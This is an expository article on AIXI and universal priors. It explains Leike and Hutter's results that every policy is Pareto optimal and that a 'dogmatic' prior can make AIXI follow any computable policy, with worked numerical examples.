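# Bad universal priors and the triviality of Pareto optimality for AIXI

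## What are AIXI and a universal prior?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 to answer how an agent with unlimited computing power should act in a world it knows nothing about in advance. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program can describe, gives more weight to those with short descriptions, and takes the actions that bring the most reward on the weighted average. No computer can do this exactly, so AIXI serves as an ideal against which to judge real agents. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, still treat it as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

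These weights are called a universal prior, and someone has to choose them. They are usually based on the length of descriptions in a particular programming language, and different languages give different weights. The choice makes little difference to pure prediction in the long run, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can be decisive for AIXI. Some universal priors lead AIXI to imitate foolish policies, and the existing proofs that AIXI is optimal establish either something true of every policy or something that holds only relative to the prior.

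### The agent and its environment

In the model, at each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment responds with an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. Leike's doctoral thesis under Hutter, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor commands, its observations are camera and sensor data, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

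The history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy π maps each history to the next action, or to probabilities of actions. In the theory, an agent is just its policy. An environment ν specifies the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the agent's latest action. The agent does not know the true environment, μ.

There are only finitely many actions, observations and rewards, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. Restricting rewards to this range loses little generality, since rescaling a bounded reward does not change which policy is best. The environment may depend on the entire history and may contain traps, whereas much work on learning agents assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant, or that the agent can always get back to where it was.

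Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gave an example of the harm traps can do. The agent has two actions, and only its first choice matters. One choice leads to heaven, where the reward is 1 forever whatever the agent does, and the other leads to hell, where the reward is 0 forever. In one environment action 0 leads to heaven and action 1 to hell, and in a second environment the actions are swapped. An agent that knows which environment it is in can choose heaven, but without that knowledge, either action leads to hell in one of the two environments. Tossing a coin earns half the maximum on average in both, but an agent that lands in hell can't use what it has learned to escape. So no policy comes close to the best achievable result in both environments.

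### Value and discounting

To compare policies one needs a number, and the plain sum of an endless stream of rewards may be infinite. The remedy is a discount γₜ, a non-negative weight on the reward at step t, with all the discounts adding up to a finite total. Write Γₜ for the sum of the discounts from step t onwards. The value of policy π in environment ν, after a history h that leads up to step t, is then

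V(π, ν | h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …],

where E stands for the expectation over the chances in both the environment and the policy. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1, so that heaven has value 1 and hell has value 0.

The most common choice is geometric discounting, γₜ = γ^t for some fixed γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, after the division, the next reward counts for 0.1, the one after it for 0.09, the one after that for 0.081, and so on. A policy that earns 0.5 at every step has value 0.5. A patient policy that earns nothing for ten steps and 1 at every step thereafter has a lower value, 0.9^10, or about 0.35. With γ = 0.99 in the same environment, the patient policy has the higher value, 0.99^10, or about 0.90.

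The effective horizon measures how far ahead such an agent looks. For a small fraction ε, the effective horizon at step t is the smallest number of steps k for which Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ is at most ε, so the steps after those k carry at most a fraction ε of the remaining weight. For ε = 0.01, it is 44 steps when γ = 0.9 and 459 steps when γ = 0.99. Proofs about AIXI rely heavily on the fact that two policies that act alike up to the effective horizon have nearly the same value. With γ = 0.9, two policies that act alike for the first 44 steps differ in initial value by at most 0.01 in every environment, because the later steps carry so little weight.

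The horizon stays fixed under geometric discounting but not under other discounts. With γₜ = 1/t², about half the remaining weight lies in the next t steps, so the agent looks ahead about as many steps as it has already taken. A discount that drops to zero after some step m gives the agent a finite lifetime.

### From programs to weights

An environment is computable if some program, given the history and the latest action, can calculate the probability of each observation and reward to any desired precision. AIXI uses a slightly larger class, the lower semicomputable environments. An environment is in this class if some program can produce a rising series of estimates that converges to each probability, even if the program never gives a bound on the remaining error.

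The larger class is easier to handle because one can list all its members by going through every Turing machine of a suitable type. Some of these machines at some point compute forever without printing anything more, so the probabilities of the next observation and reward may add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter suggest interpreting the shortfall as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, but note that nothing depends on this interpretation. Steps that never happen add no reward when value is calculated. People often call this class "all computable environments", which is slightly loose. The class is very broad. Leike points out that quantum mechanics and general relativity are both computable theories, and that no evidence suggests the physical universe is not computable.

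A universal Turing machine is a machine that can run any program. One may think of it as a programming language together with its interpreter. Fix one such machine and write K(ν) for the length, in bits, of the shortest description of environment ν on it. (Strictly, this is the shortest program that prints ν's number in the list of environments.) The standard universal prior gives ν the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

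An environment with a 10-bit description gets weight 1/1024, and one with a 20-bit description gets about a millionth. This preference for short descriptions is a form of Ockham's razor, though every environment keeps some weight. The weights total at most 1 because no valid program is the beginning of another. If coin flips determine the machine's input bits, a particular n-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−n). Two different programs cannot both come up in one run, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

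The definition of a universal prior is broader than this recipe. Any assignment of positive weight to every environment in the class qualifies, as long as the total is at most 1. A lemma by Leike and Hutter implies that one can scale the standard weights down to 1 per cent, give the other 99 per cent to any single environment in the class, and still have a universal prior. A universal prior can therefore put almost all its weight on a bizarre environment. Requiring the recipe does not by itself prevent this, because one can design a universal machine on which some very complicated environment has a very short program.

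### The mixture and AIXI

Averaging all the environments, each with its weight, gives the universal mixture:

ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν.

For any sequence of actions, the probability that ξ assigns to a sequence of observations and rewards is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the individual environments assign to it. If a program can approximate the weights from below, as it can for 2^(−K), the mixture ξ is itself an environment in the class, which is useful for constructing bad priors.

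As the history grows, Bayes' rule updates the weights by multiplying each environment's weight by the probability it gave to the latest observation, then rescaling. Suppose environment A has a 5-bit description and treats the observations as fair coin flips, while environment B has a 10-bit description and predicts a specific pattern with certainty. A starts ahead by 32 to 1. Each observation that fits the pattern halves A's lead, which offsets one bit of B's extra description length, so the two are level after 5 observations and B is ahead by 1024 to 1 after 15.

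AIXI is a policy that maximises value in the mixture ξ after every history. Finding its next action would mean working through all possible futures, taking the highest value wherever the agent acts and the ξ-weighted average wherever the environment responds. Such a policy always exists if rewards are bounded, there are finitely many actions and percepts, and the discounts have a finite sum. If two actions tie for best, a policy can choose either, so the same mixture can have several AIXIs.

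A policy's value in the mixture is the average of its values in the individual environments, using the environments' current weights. AIXI is defined to maximize this average. Other policies can do better in particular environments, but none has a higher average under the same prior. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. The same average, called Legg–Hutter intelligence, is also used to measure how intelligent a policy is.

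### Why the machine hardly matters for prediction

Ray Solomonoff used a mixture of this kind in the 1960s for a simpler task, guessing the next symbol of a sequence without taking any actions. If some program prints an endless sequence of bits, and one always guesses the bit that the mixture makes more probable, one makes at most K errors over the entire sequence, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A wrong guess means that the true bit had probability at most one half. The probability of the sequence so far is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, so every error at least halves it. But it can never fall below 2^(−K), because the shortest program alone contributes that much, so there can be at most K errors.

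The mixture thus makes at most 1,000 errors on a pattern with a 1,000-bit program. Leike obtains a slightly looser figure, about 1.4 errors per bit of program, from a more general bound that also covers random sequences. No predictor can avoid errors when the source is random, so the fair comparison is with one that knows the true probabilities. Hutter shows that the mixture's excess loss over that predictor grows no faster than the square root of the number of predictions, so the excess per prediction shrinks toward zero.

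If we switch to a different universal machine, the new machine can run the old one's programs by using a fixed translator program. If the translator is c bits long, the shortest description of anything grows by at most c bits, where c depends only on the two machines. This is the invariance theorem, and it implies that the bound on the number of prediction errors also rises by at most c.

The constant may be very large. If the machine is awkward enough, the bound may allow a million errors on a sequence that a better machine would learn after twenty errors. Leike notes that this rules out any machine-independent guarantee for a finite time. But if some program prints the sequence, the errors eventually stop on every machine. For this sort of reason, the choice of machine is "often considered irrelevant", as Genewein and colleagues put it, though they add that it may matter in practice.

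### Why this does not carry over to an agent

The proof for prediction relies on two conditions that an agent can't count on. The next bit arrives whatever the predictor guessed, so the predictor always finds out when it was wrong, and each wrong guess adds only one error.

The heaven and hell environments both have very short descriptions, so a bound on loss that grew only with K would be small, yet a single wrong action forfeits all future reward. Hutter's second example has no traps. At every step, the agent chooses among a million actions, and the same one always earns reward 1 while the rest earn 0. About 20 bits are enough to specify the right action. But a policy without that information can only try the actions one after another, and whatever order it follows, there is an environment in which the right one comes last. The number of errors can approach 2^K, here about a million, whereas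 the bound for prediction would be about 20. Hutter concluded that no useful bound for agents depends on K alone. He did not count this against AIXI, since every other agent without inside knowledge has the same problem. That is fair, but AIXI still lacks the guarantee that made Solomonoff's predictor so attractive.

It also removes the protection against a poor choice of machine. Suppose a change of machine lengthens the description of the true environment by ten bits, which cuts that environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. A predictor recovers after about ten informative observations, but by then an agent may have used the distorted weights to choose between heaven and hell. Leike and Hutter therefore state that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

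Something does survive, under the name of on-policy convergence. Let a policy π act in the true environment μ. As the history h that it generates grows, then with probability 1

V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, μ | h) → 0.

As the agent follows a policy, the value that the mixture ξ forecasts for that policy approaches its true value. This happens because the true environment μ has positive weight in ξ, so ξ gives every event at least that weight times its true probability, and the evidence the agent gathers eventually corrects the forecasts. The result holds for any policy, including AIXI's, and for any universal prior. It does not establish how a policy's value compares with the best achievable value. AIXI learns the value of its own policy but may never learn the value of actions it doesn't try.

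A small example shows how this can go wrong. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose action a always gives a reward of 0.5. Environments in which action b always gives a reward of 0.9 have weight 0.4, and environments in which b gives no reward have weight 0.6. If the agent can return to a after a disappointment, trying b is worth 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.63. This is more than 0.5, so AIXI tries b. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because an action's value already includes the future reward expected from what the agent learns by taking it. But if the bad outcome is hell, where the reward is 0 forever, trying b is worth only 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and AIXI stays with a.

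The agent keeps choosing a forever. Both groups of environments make the same predictions as long as it does, so no observation ever shifts the weights 0.4 and 0.6. If b in fact gives a reward of 0.9, the agent gives up 0.4 of reward at every step. Its forecast of 0.5 for its own policy is still exactly right, so this is consistent with on-policy convergence. The dogmatic prior, the central construction of the 2015 paper, is a general method for creating this situation.

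### The expectation that AIXI would be optimal

Hutter had hoped for much more than on-policy convergence. In 2003 he called an agent universally optimal if no program could solve problems or learn significantly faster, and his main claim was that AIXI was expected to have this property. He acknowledged that a proof would also need forecasts to converge for actions the agent does not take, and that in some relevant environments they do not. He also wrote that AIXI "(slightly)" depends on the choice of universal machine.

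Hutter repeated the claim in his 2005 book, which Leike quotes: "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." His *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) lists the senses in which AIXI had been proved optimal and still calls it "likely also optimal in other/stronger senses".

According to its abstract, the 2015 paper, which Hutter co-authored, undermines all existing senses of optimality for AIXI. It does not offer a stronger one. One of the undermined properties is Pareto optimality, which Hutter had proved for AIXI in 2002 and regarded as a necessary condition for any agent that aims to be optimal. In his thesis, Leike concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of prior, until someone puts forward new arguments.

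## Why is every policy Pareto optimal?

Since so much depends on AIXI's prior, it would be useful to have a standard of good behaviour that doesn't depend on one, and Pareto optimality seemed to be such a standard. In economics, where the term comes from, an allocation is Pareto optimal if no change would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Similarly, an agent's policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better in one environment without doing worse in another.

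Write V(π, ν) for the value of policy π in environment ν at the very start, before any action. Within a given class of environments, a policy σ dominates π if

V(σ, ν) ≥ V(π, ν) for every environment ν in the class, and V(σ, ν) > V(π, ν) for at least one.

The policy π is Pareto optimal in the class if no policy dominates it.

Suppose the two heaven and hell environments, with actions a and b, also have an action c, and only the first action matters. Starting with c gives a reward of 0.4 at every step in both environments, so a policy that does this has value 0.4 in both. Starting with a has value 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so it does not dominate c, and neither does starting with b. But a fair coin toss between a and b has value 0.5 in both environments, so it dominates c. We can therefore rule out c without any view about which environment is more likely, though we would need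 such a view to choose between a, b and the coin.

### Why AIXI is Pareto optimal

In 2002, Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose some policy σ dominated AIXI. Multiply σ's value in each environment by that environment's weight, add up the results, and do the same for AIXI. Every weight is positive, and σ does better somewhere and worse nowhere, so

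Σ w(ν) · V(σ, ν) > Σ w(ν) · V(AIXI, ν).

But these sums are the two policies' values in the universal mixture, where AIXI has the highest value by definition, so no such σ exists.

The argument needs the weights to be positive, because a policy could do better in an environment of weight 0 without raising its weighted sum. It assumes almost nothing else, and Hutter stresses that the result holds with "no conditions at all imposed" on the class of environments. He also stated a version for discounted rewards that covers randomised policies and applies after every history, not only at the start.

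Pareto optimality seemed to be a merit of AIXI that did not depend on its prior. The proof uses the prior's weights, but the conclusion does not mention them, so even someone who rejects the prior must accept that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter called Pareto optimality a natural requirement for an optimal policy.

The proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal works for any universal prior, including one that puts 99 per cent of its weight on a bizarre environment, so Pareto optimality cannot distinguish a sensible prior from an absurd one. Leike and Hutter proved that it cannot even distinguish AIXI from a policy that never learns anything.

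### The proof that every policy qualifies

Every policy is provably Pareto optimal in any class that contains all the environments AIXI considers. To illustrate the proof, let π be the policy that always takes action a. Let σ be the policy that takes a twice, then takes b from then on if neither attempt brought any reward, and otherwise stays with a. In an environment ρ where b always pays 1 and a always pays 0, σ has value 0.81 when γ = 0.9, while π has value 0. But σ does not dominate π, because π does better than σ in some other environment in the class.

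Suppose that it does, or more generally that some σ dominates some π. Then σ has a higher value than π in some environment ρ. The two policies earn the same rewards until they first take different actions, so σ's advantage in ρ must come after that point. There may be many histories at which they can first differ, and σ's total advantage is a weighted sum of its advantages after each one. Since the total is positive, at least one term is positive. Let h be the shortest history with a positive term, using alphabetical order to break ties, and let k be the step at which the actions differ. Because σ gains something from step k onwards, some discount weight must remain at that point, so Γₖ > 0. In the example, h consists of two attempts at a without reward, and k is 3.

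We can now build a new environment β. For the first k − 1 steps, β produces the observations and rewards of h, whatever the agent does. If the agent then takes the action at step k that π takes after h, it goes to heaven; otherwise, it goes to hell. Leike and Hutter call β a "buddy environment" of π.

Both policies pass through h in β, because each of them takes the actions in h when it receives the observations and rewards in h. So they collect the same rewards before step k. From step k onwards π earns 1 at every step and σ earns 0. The difference is therefore

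V(π, β) − V(σ, β) = Γₖ/Γ₁ > 0.

With γ = 0.9, this is 0.9^(k−1), or 0.81 for a split at step 3. The replayed rewards don't affect the gap. If they had been 0.5 and 1 instead of 0 and 0, both policies would have received another 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.14, for totals of 0.95 and 0.14.

So π does better than σ in β. Since β is in the class, σ does not dominate π. The same argument applies to any two policies, so no policy dominates any other.

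In the example, β is a world in which giving up on a after two failures is a fatal mistake. The challenger gains 0.81 over the stubborn policy in ρ and loses 0.81 to it in β. The gain and loss need not be equal in general, and Pareto optimality doesn't depend on their sizes. If the policies diverge at step 45, the challenger loses only 0.9^44, or slightly less than 0.01, in the buddy environment. A challenger could be better by 0.5 in a million other environments and still fail to dominate because of that one small loss.

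### Which environments the proof needs

The buddy environment has to be in the class, so some program must compute it. Such a program exists even if no program computes π, because it only has to contain the k − 1 observations and rewards in h and the single action that π takes after h, which are finitely many facts. For example, suppose π takes action a at step t if the t-th computer program eventually halts, and b if that program runs forever. No program computes π, because no program can decide in general whether others halt. But a buddy environment for a split at step 3 depends only on whether program 3 halts. We can write one version of β in which a leads to heaven and another in which b does. Both are computable, and one of them is the buddy, even if nobody knows which.

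This is also why the proof uses a different buddy for each challenger. A single environment that punished every departure from π would have to compute π's action after every history, which no program can do if π is incomputable.

The 2015 proof covers policies that take a definite action after each history. In his thesis, Leike extended it to policies that randomise. Two such policies first split at a history h after which they give some action different probabilities. Choose an action that π takes with a higher probability than σ does, and let it lead to heaven and all others to hell. The gap is then

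(p − q) · s · Γₖ/Γ₁,

where p and q are the probabilities with which π and σ take the chosen action after h, and s is the probability that the agent takes all the earlier actions in h. With p = 0.6, q = 0.5, s = 0.25 and a split at step 3, the gap is about 0.02.

The environment in Leike's proof ignores the actions before step k. A randomising agent may reach step k by sequences of actions other than the one in h, and after some of these σ may be more likely than π to take the chosen action, which could cancel the gap. We can fix this by having the environment send the agent to hell as soon as its actions differ from those in h. Both policies are equally likely to go to hell this way before the split, so the formula holds.

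The same result holds for much smaller classes of environments. A buddy environment for a deterministic policy is itself deterministic and needs only k + 2 internal states: one for each step up to the split, one for heaven and one for hell (five in the example). The agent may be unable to tell from its latest observation which state it is in. Such environments are called finite-state partially observable Markov decision processes, and Leike and Hutter point out that Pareto optimality is already trivial for them. Leike also proved the theorem for any class that contains the computable environments whose probabilities add up to 1, so the result doesn't depend on including environments whose probabilities add up to less.

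Pareto optimality can exclude a policy only if the class of environments leaves out that policy's buddies. The small class at the start of this section excluded action c because none of its environments favoured c. If we add a third environment, in which c leads to heaven and a and b lead to hell, the coin toss scores 0 there and c scores 1, so starting with c becomes Pareto optimal.

Recall the class in which one action out of a million always pays 1 and the rest always pay 0. A policy that finds the paying action and then leaves it is not Pareto optimal, because a policy that stays does at least as well in every environment and better in one. The stubborn policy is not Pareto optimal either, because repeating an action that has paid nothing only delays the search. The remaining policies differ only in the order in which they try the actions, and every order is Pareto optimal. With just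 three actions and γ = 0.9, the order a, b, c has value 1 if a is the paying action, 0.9 if b is and 0.81 if c is. The reverse order has values 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in the same three cases. Pareto optimality therefore rules out wasted steps here, but choosing an order still requires some idea of which action is likely to pay.

### Prediction without actions

The construction relies on the agent's power to change its own future. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (2003), Hutter studied Pareto optimality for a predictor, which has no such power. He proved that the mixture ξ is Pareto optimal by several measures, including the expected number of errors and the squared distance between the predicted and the true probabilities. By squared distance, every other predictor does worse than ξ in at least one environment. Hutter noted that mixtures with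 other positive weights are also Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality does not single out one prior.

Part of the construction carries over to prediction. A sequence can begin with any finite string, so it can replay the history up to the point where two predictors first disagree. But it can't then send one predictor to heaven and the other to hell, because it continues in the same way whatever they guessed. A right guess at step k therefore gains only one correct answer, and a challenger that guesses wrongly there may make up for it later.

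Pareto optimality is nevertheless trivial for predictors too, at least if one counts errors over a fixed number of steps n. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and among those that share a given beginning, half continue with a 0 and half with a 1. Every predictor that makes definite guesses is therefore wrong on exactly half of the strings at each step, and makes n · 2^(n−1) errors in total. If one predictor makes fewer errors than another on some string, it must make more on a different string, and the class of all computable sequences includes continuations of both. So even a predictor that always guesses 0 is Pareto optimal.

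Hutter used a similar average in the same paper, calling it "a sort of No-Free-Lunch theorem", and remarked in passing that "for search and optimization every algorithm is Pareto-optimal". He first extended the remark to AIXI twelve years later, in the paper with Leike.

Losing Pareto optimality as a criterion does little harm for predictors, because they have a stronger guarantee. Hutter shows that the expected squared distance between ξ's probabilities and the true ones, summed over all steps, is at most ln(1/w(μ)), where w(μ) is the weight of the true environment. This bound is about 6.9 if the weight is 2^(−10), and about 20.8 if a worse prior lowers the weight to 2^(−30). Because the sum is finite, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities under any prior that gives μ positive weight. The predictor that always guesses 0 is Pareto optimal but has no such guarantee.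 AIXI has the guarantee only for the observations it receives while following its own policy.

### Admissibility in statistics

Statisticians have long used the same criterion, which they call admissibility. A procedure, such as a formula for estimating an average from data, is admissible if no other procedure has an expected loss that is at least as low for every possible truth and lower for at least one. This is Pareto optimality when the possible truths are environments and the procedures are policies. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, call admissibility "admittedly weak". An estimator that ignores the data and always answers 7 is often admissible, because no other estimator does as well if the truth is 7.

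Admissibility does rule out some procedures, occasionally including a respectable one. In 1955, Charles Stein showed that when one estimates three or more averages at once from normally distributed measurements, using each measurement as the estimate of its own average is inadmissible if one scores by total squared error. The possibilities in this problem differ only in their averages. AIXI's class of environments has no such structure, and whenever two policies disagree, it includes an environment that favours the first and another that favours the second.

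Admissibility is closely linked to priors. Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, proved that under strong assumptions every admissible procedure minimises the average loss for some prior. Hutter wondered in 2003 when something similar holds for predictors. Duanmu and colleagues proved without Wald's assumptions that, if statistical procedures may randomise, a procedure is admissible exactly when it minimises the average loss for a prior that gives every possible truth positive weight. Some of these weights may be infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

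Together with Leike and Hutter's theorem, this implies that every policy has the highest average value under some prior of this extended kind. In AIXI's class, any policy that is optimal under some prior is also Pareto optimal, even though Pareto optimality seemed to avoid the choice of a prior.

### Unranked policies are not equally good

Every policy is Pareto optimal, but not all policies are equally good. If two policies differ in value anywhere, each does better than the other in some environment, and the differences can be large. An agent acting in ρ does far better with the challenger than with the stubborn policy. Pareto optimality provides no way to compare the challenger's gain in ρ with its loss in β.

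β has a fairly short description, so the usual preference for simple environments does not rule it out, even if a world that punishes agents for giving up after two failures may be too contrived to worry about. Anyone who wants β to count for less than ρ can exclude it from the class, which gives up the aim of covering all computable environments, or give it less weight, which means choosing a prior. Hutter remarked in 2002 that a large gain in many environments may be worth a small loss in a few. His "balanced" version of Pareto optimality allows such trade-offs, but it uses the prior's weights to make them. Worst-case and regret criteria compare policies without these weights, but they have their own difficulties.

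The 2002 theorem about AIXI remains true, and an optimal agent must still be Pareto optimal. But policies that act at random or try to earn as little reward as possible are also Pareto optimal.

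## How can a prior make AIXI follow any policy?

In an earlier example, AIXI kept choosing an action that gave a reward of 0.5 because its prior gave weight 0.6 to environments in which the alternative led to hell. That prior dealt with a single choice between two actions. Leike and Hutter showed how to construct a prior that makes AIXI follow a given computable policy, however complicated or foolish. They call this a dogmatic prior because the threat of hell makes AIXI conform to the policy as if it were an ideology.

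### The theorem

Let π be a computable policy that takes a definite action after each history, let ξ be a universal mixture, and let ε be a small positive number. Then there is another universal mixture ξ′ with the following property. After every history h in which the agent has acted as π would, and for which

V(π, ξ | h) > ε,

the action that π takes next is the only one that maximises value in ξ′.

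An AIXI that uses ξ′ therefore follows π from the first step for as long as the condition holds. Only one action is optimal, so AIXI has no ties to break.

The condition is that, under the original mixture ξ, the expected future reward of π after h is greater than ε. A poor policy can meet this condition. For example, with ε = 0.01, a policy expected to earn 0.02 meets it even if another policy would earn 1. The designer of the prior can also choose any ε above zero, however small.

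### Building the threat

The recipe uses one specially built environment, δ. While the agent acts as π would, δ produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. The first time the agent does anything else, δ sends it to hell, starting with the reward for that action.

For δ to be in the class, some program must be able to approximate its probabilities from below. The program compares each of the agent's actions with π's and runs the approximation of ξ as long as they match. This assumes that a program can approximate ξ from below, as it can for the standard prior. π must be computable because δ, unlike a buddy environment, has to detect any departure from π at any step.

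The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ · δ + (ε/2) · ξ.

The mixture ξ′ is still universal. Each environment ν had weight w(ν) in ξ, so it has weight (ε/2) · w(ν) in ξ′, and δ has an extra ½. These weights are all positive and add up to at most ½ + ε/2, which is less than 1 if ε is less than 1. Larger values of ε don't matter because no policy's value exceeds 1.

With ε = 0.1, an environment that had weight 1/1024 now has weight 1/20,480, and the weights total at most 0.55. The total can be less than 1 because Bayes' rule rescales the weights, so only their ratio matters. Here that ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of δ over ξ.

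This change would do little harm to a predictor. Dividing every weight by 20 raises the bound on its errors by the base-2 logarithm of 20, or about 4.3 errors over the entire sequence.

### Why AIXI obeys

Suppose the agent has followed π up to some history h that meets the condition. We need to show that following π now has higher value than deviating from it.

δ and ξ gave the same probability to every observation and reward in h, so Bayes' rule has multiplied their weights by the same factor, and the ratio between them is still 1 to ε. After rescaling, δ has weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ has weight ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1, these weights are 10/11 and 1/11, however long h is.

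The agent does learn during those million steps. Within ξ, weight moves towards the environments that predict well, which also improves the forecasts of δ. But the agent never departs from the policy, so it gets no evidence about whether departing would lead to hell.

If the agent keeps following π, then δ and ξ agree about everything that will happen. The value of π in the new mixture is therefore the same as in the old one:

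V(π, ξ′ | h) = V(π, ξ | h) > ε.

If it takes any other action, it will earn nothing in δ. In ξ it can earn at most 1 at every step. So the value of departing is at most

1/(1 + ε) · 0 + ε/(1 + ε) · 1 = ε/(1 + ε),

which is less than ε. So π's action is the only optimal one, which completes the proof.

The agent's forecast for its own policy is not distorted at all, since π has the same value in ξ′ as in ξ.

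### A two-armed bandit

A bandit is an environment in which the agent repeatedly chooses between several arms, each of which gives rewards with its own fixed probabilities. Suppose the left arm always gives a reward of 0.2 and the right arm, which the agent has never pulled, always gives 1. Let π be the policy of always pulling left, let ε = 0.1, and suppose the agent has pulled left often enough that π has a value of 0.2 under ξ.

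AIXI pulls left because staying with the left arm is worth 0.2, while pulling right is worth at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, even if the right arm gives reward 1 in every environment that still has weight in ξ. At the next step the weights of δ and ξ are still 10/11 and 1/11, so AIXI pulls left again. It keeps doing this forever and gives up 0.8 of reward at every step.

With the original mixture ξ, AIXI might well have tried the right arm. Suppose ξ assigns a 30 per cent chance that this arm always gives reward 1 and a 70 per cent chance that it always gives 0. If the agent gets 0, it can go back to the left arm. With γ = 0.9, trying the right arm has value 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.43, more than twice the value of staying. Under ξ′, the same plan has one eleventh of that value, or about 0.04. The dogmatic prior multiplies the value of any departure from the policy by ε/(1 +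 ε) and leaves the value of following the policy unchanged.

A merely pessimistic prior would have a much weaker effect. Suppose the agent is sure that it is in an ordinary bandit but thinks the right arm probably gives no reward. If it tries the right arm and gets nothing, it loses only one reward of 0.2. With γ = 0.9, the right arm is worth trying if the chance that it gives a reward of 1 is above 2.4 per cent. With γ = 0.99, a chance of 0.25 per cent is enough, because a more patient agent gives more weight to the later rewards. If a bad outcome means hell instead, the chance has to be above 20 per cent, however patient the agent is. This difference helps explain an exception that Leike and Hutter mention, for agents whose horizon grows without limit and whose prior covers only a simple kind of environment in which they can always return to where they were.

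### When the guarantee lapses

Now suppose the left arm gives a reward of only 0.05. The forecast for π is then below ε = 0.1, so the theorem no longer applies, but AIXI may still stay with the left arm. If the best plan that starts with the right arm has value v in ξ, it has value v/11 in ξ′, which is more than 0.05 only if v is above 0.55. With the 30 per cent chance from before, v is about 0.33 and the plan's value in ξ′ is 0.03, so AIXI stays with the left arm. If v were 0.9, the plan's value in ξ′ would be about 0.08 and AIXI would pull the right arm.

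A designer who expected such a low payoff could have chosen ε = 0.01. Switching to the right arm would then be worth at most 0.0099, so AIXI would stay with the left arm whatever ξ predicted for the right one.

Once AIXI has pulled the right arm, δ never influences its choices again. A reward of 1 is impossible in δ after a departure, so receiving one reduces δ's weight to zero. Even if the first pull yields no reward, every action now earns 0 in δ, so δ doesn't affect which action AIXI prefers. From then on, AIXI acts as it would have with the original mixture.

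Someone who controlled the rewards could therefore try to free AIXI by withholding them. How long this takes depends on ε. As a rough example, if rewards are either 0 or 1 and ξ's forecasts follow Laplace's rule of succession, the forecast chance of a 1 after n zeros in a row is 1/(n + 2). This falls to 0.1 after eight zeros, but reaches one in a million only after almost a million zeros. A single reward, perhaps given by accident, would raise the forecast again.

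Bad luck could have the same effect. If the left arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, the chance that the first eight pulls all give 0 is about 17 per cent, so the guarantee with ε = 0.1 may well stop holding early on. With ε = 0.01, the first 98 pulls would all have to give 0, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion.

### Is AIXI making a mistake?

A simple version of the construction uses two environments. In both, action 0 gives a small reward r at every step. The first time the agent takes any other action, it goes to heaven in one environment and to hell in the other. If the prior makes the hell version more than 1/r times as likely as the heaven version, any other action has value less than r/(1 + r), which is the bound from the proof with r in place of ε. Since this is less than r, AIXI repeats action 0 forever, even if it is in the environment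 where any other action leads to heaven.

However long AIXI keeps taking action 0, it cannot learn that it is not in the hell version, because that action gives the same reward r in both versions.

AIXI responds to its prior in the best possible way, so the fault, if there is one, lies in the prior. If hell is as likely as the prior makes it, it is sensible to stay with action 0, and in the hell version that choice is the right one. The two-environment example makes the fault hard to see, because one of the two possible environments does contain hell. In the bandit, the actual environment contains no hell, yet AIXI passes up a reward of 1 at every step because of a danger that exists only in an environment someone added to its prior.

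Under the dogmatic prior, the threat has a probability of 10/11 when ε = 0.1, and all values lie between 0 and 1. This differs from Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss or gain dominates a decision, though the two may seem alike. One proposed remedy for the mugging, ignoring outcomes whose probability is below some threshold, would therefore not help here. If ε were small enough, the rule would instead make the agent ignore the possibility that departing is safe.

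### Matching any policy's value

The theorem applies only while π's forecast is above ε, but Leike and Hutter derive a corollary without this condition. For any computable policy π and any ε above zero, there is a universal mixture for which AIXI's value at the start is within ε of π's value in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

The proof uses the effective horizon, which is 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. The prior only has to make AIXI copy π for that many steps, whatever happens.

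There are only finitely many histories of that length, because there are finitely many observations and rewards. If the environment can respond in just two ways at each step, there are 2^44 histories of 44 steps in which the agent follows π, or about 18 trillion. After each of them, however low the rewards have been, π has positive expected value under ξ, because ξ gives some weight to an environment that produces this history and then leads to heaven. Since there are finitely many of these values, the smallest is also positive, so we can choose a second threshold ε′ below it and build the dogmatic prior with ε′ instead of ε. The condition of the theorem then holds throughout the first 44 steps in every environment.

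One universal prior makes AIXI do almost exactly as well as a policy that does nothing, and another makes it do almost as badly as a computable policy designed to earn as little reward as possible. AIXI with the second prior can therefore score close to the lowest possible intelligence when its intelligence is measured with an ordinary prior.

The corollary compares values only at the start. AIXI may stop following π after step 44 and behave quite differently. Discounting makes this change irrelevant to the initial value, but it can still affect the agent's value from step 45 onwards.

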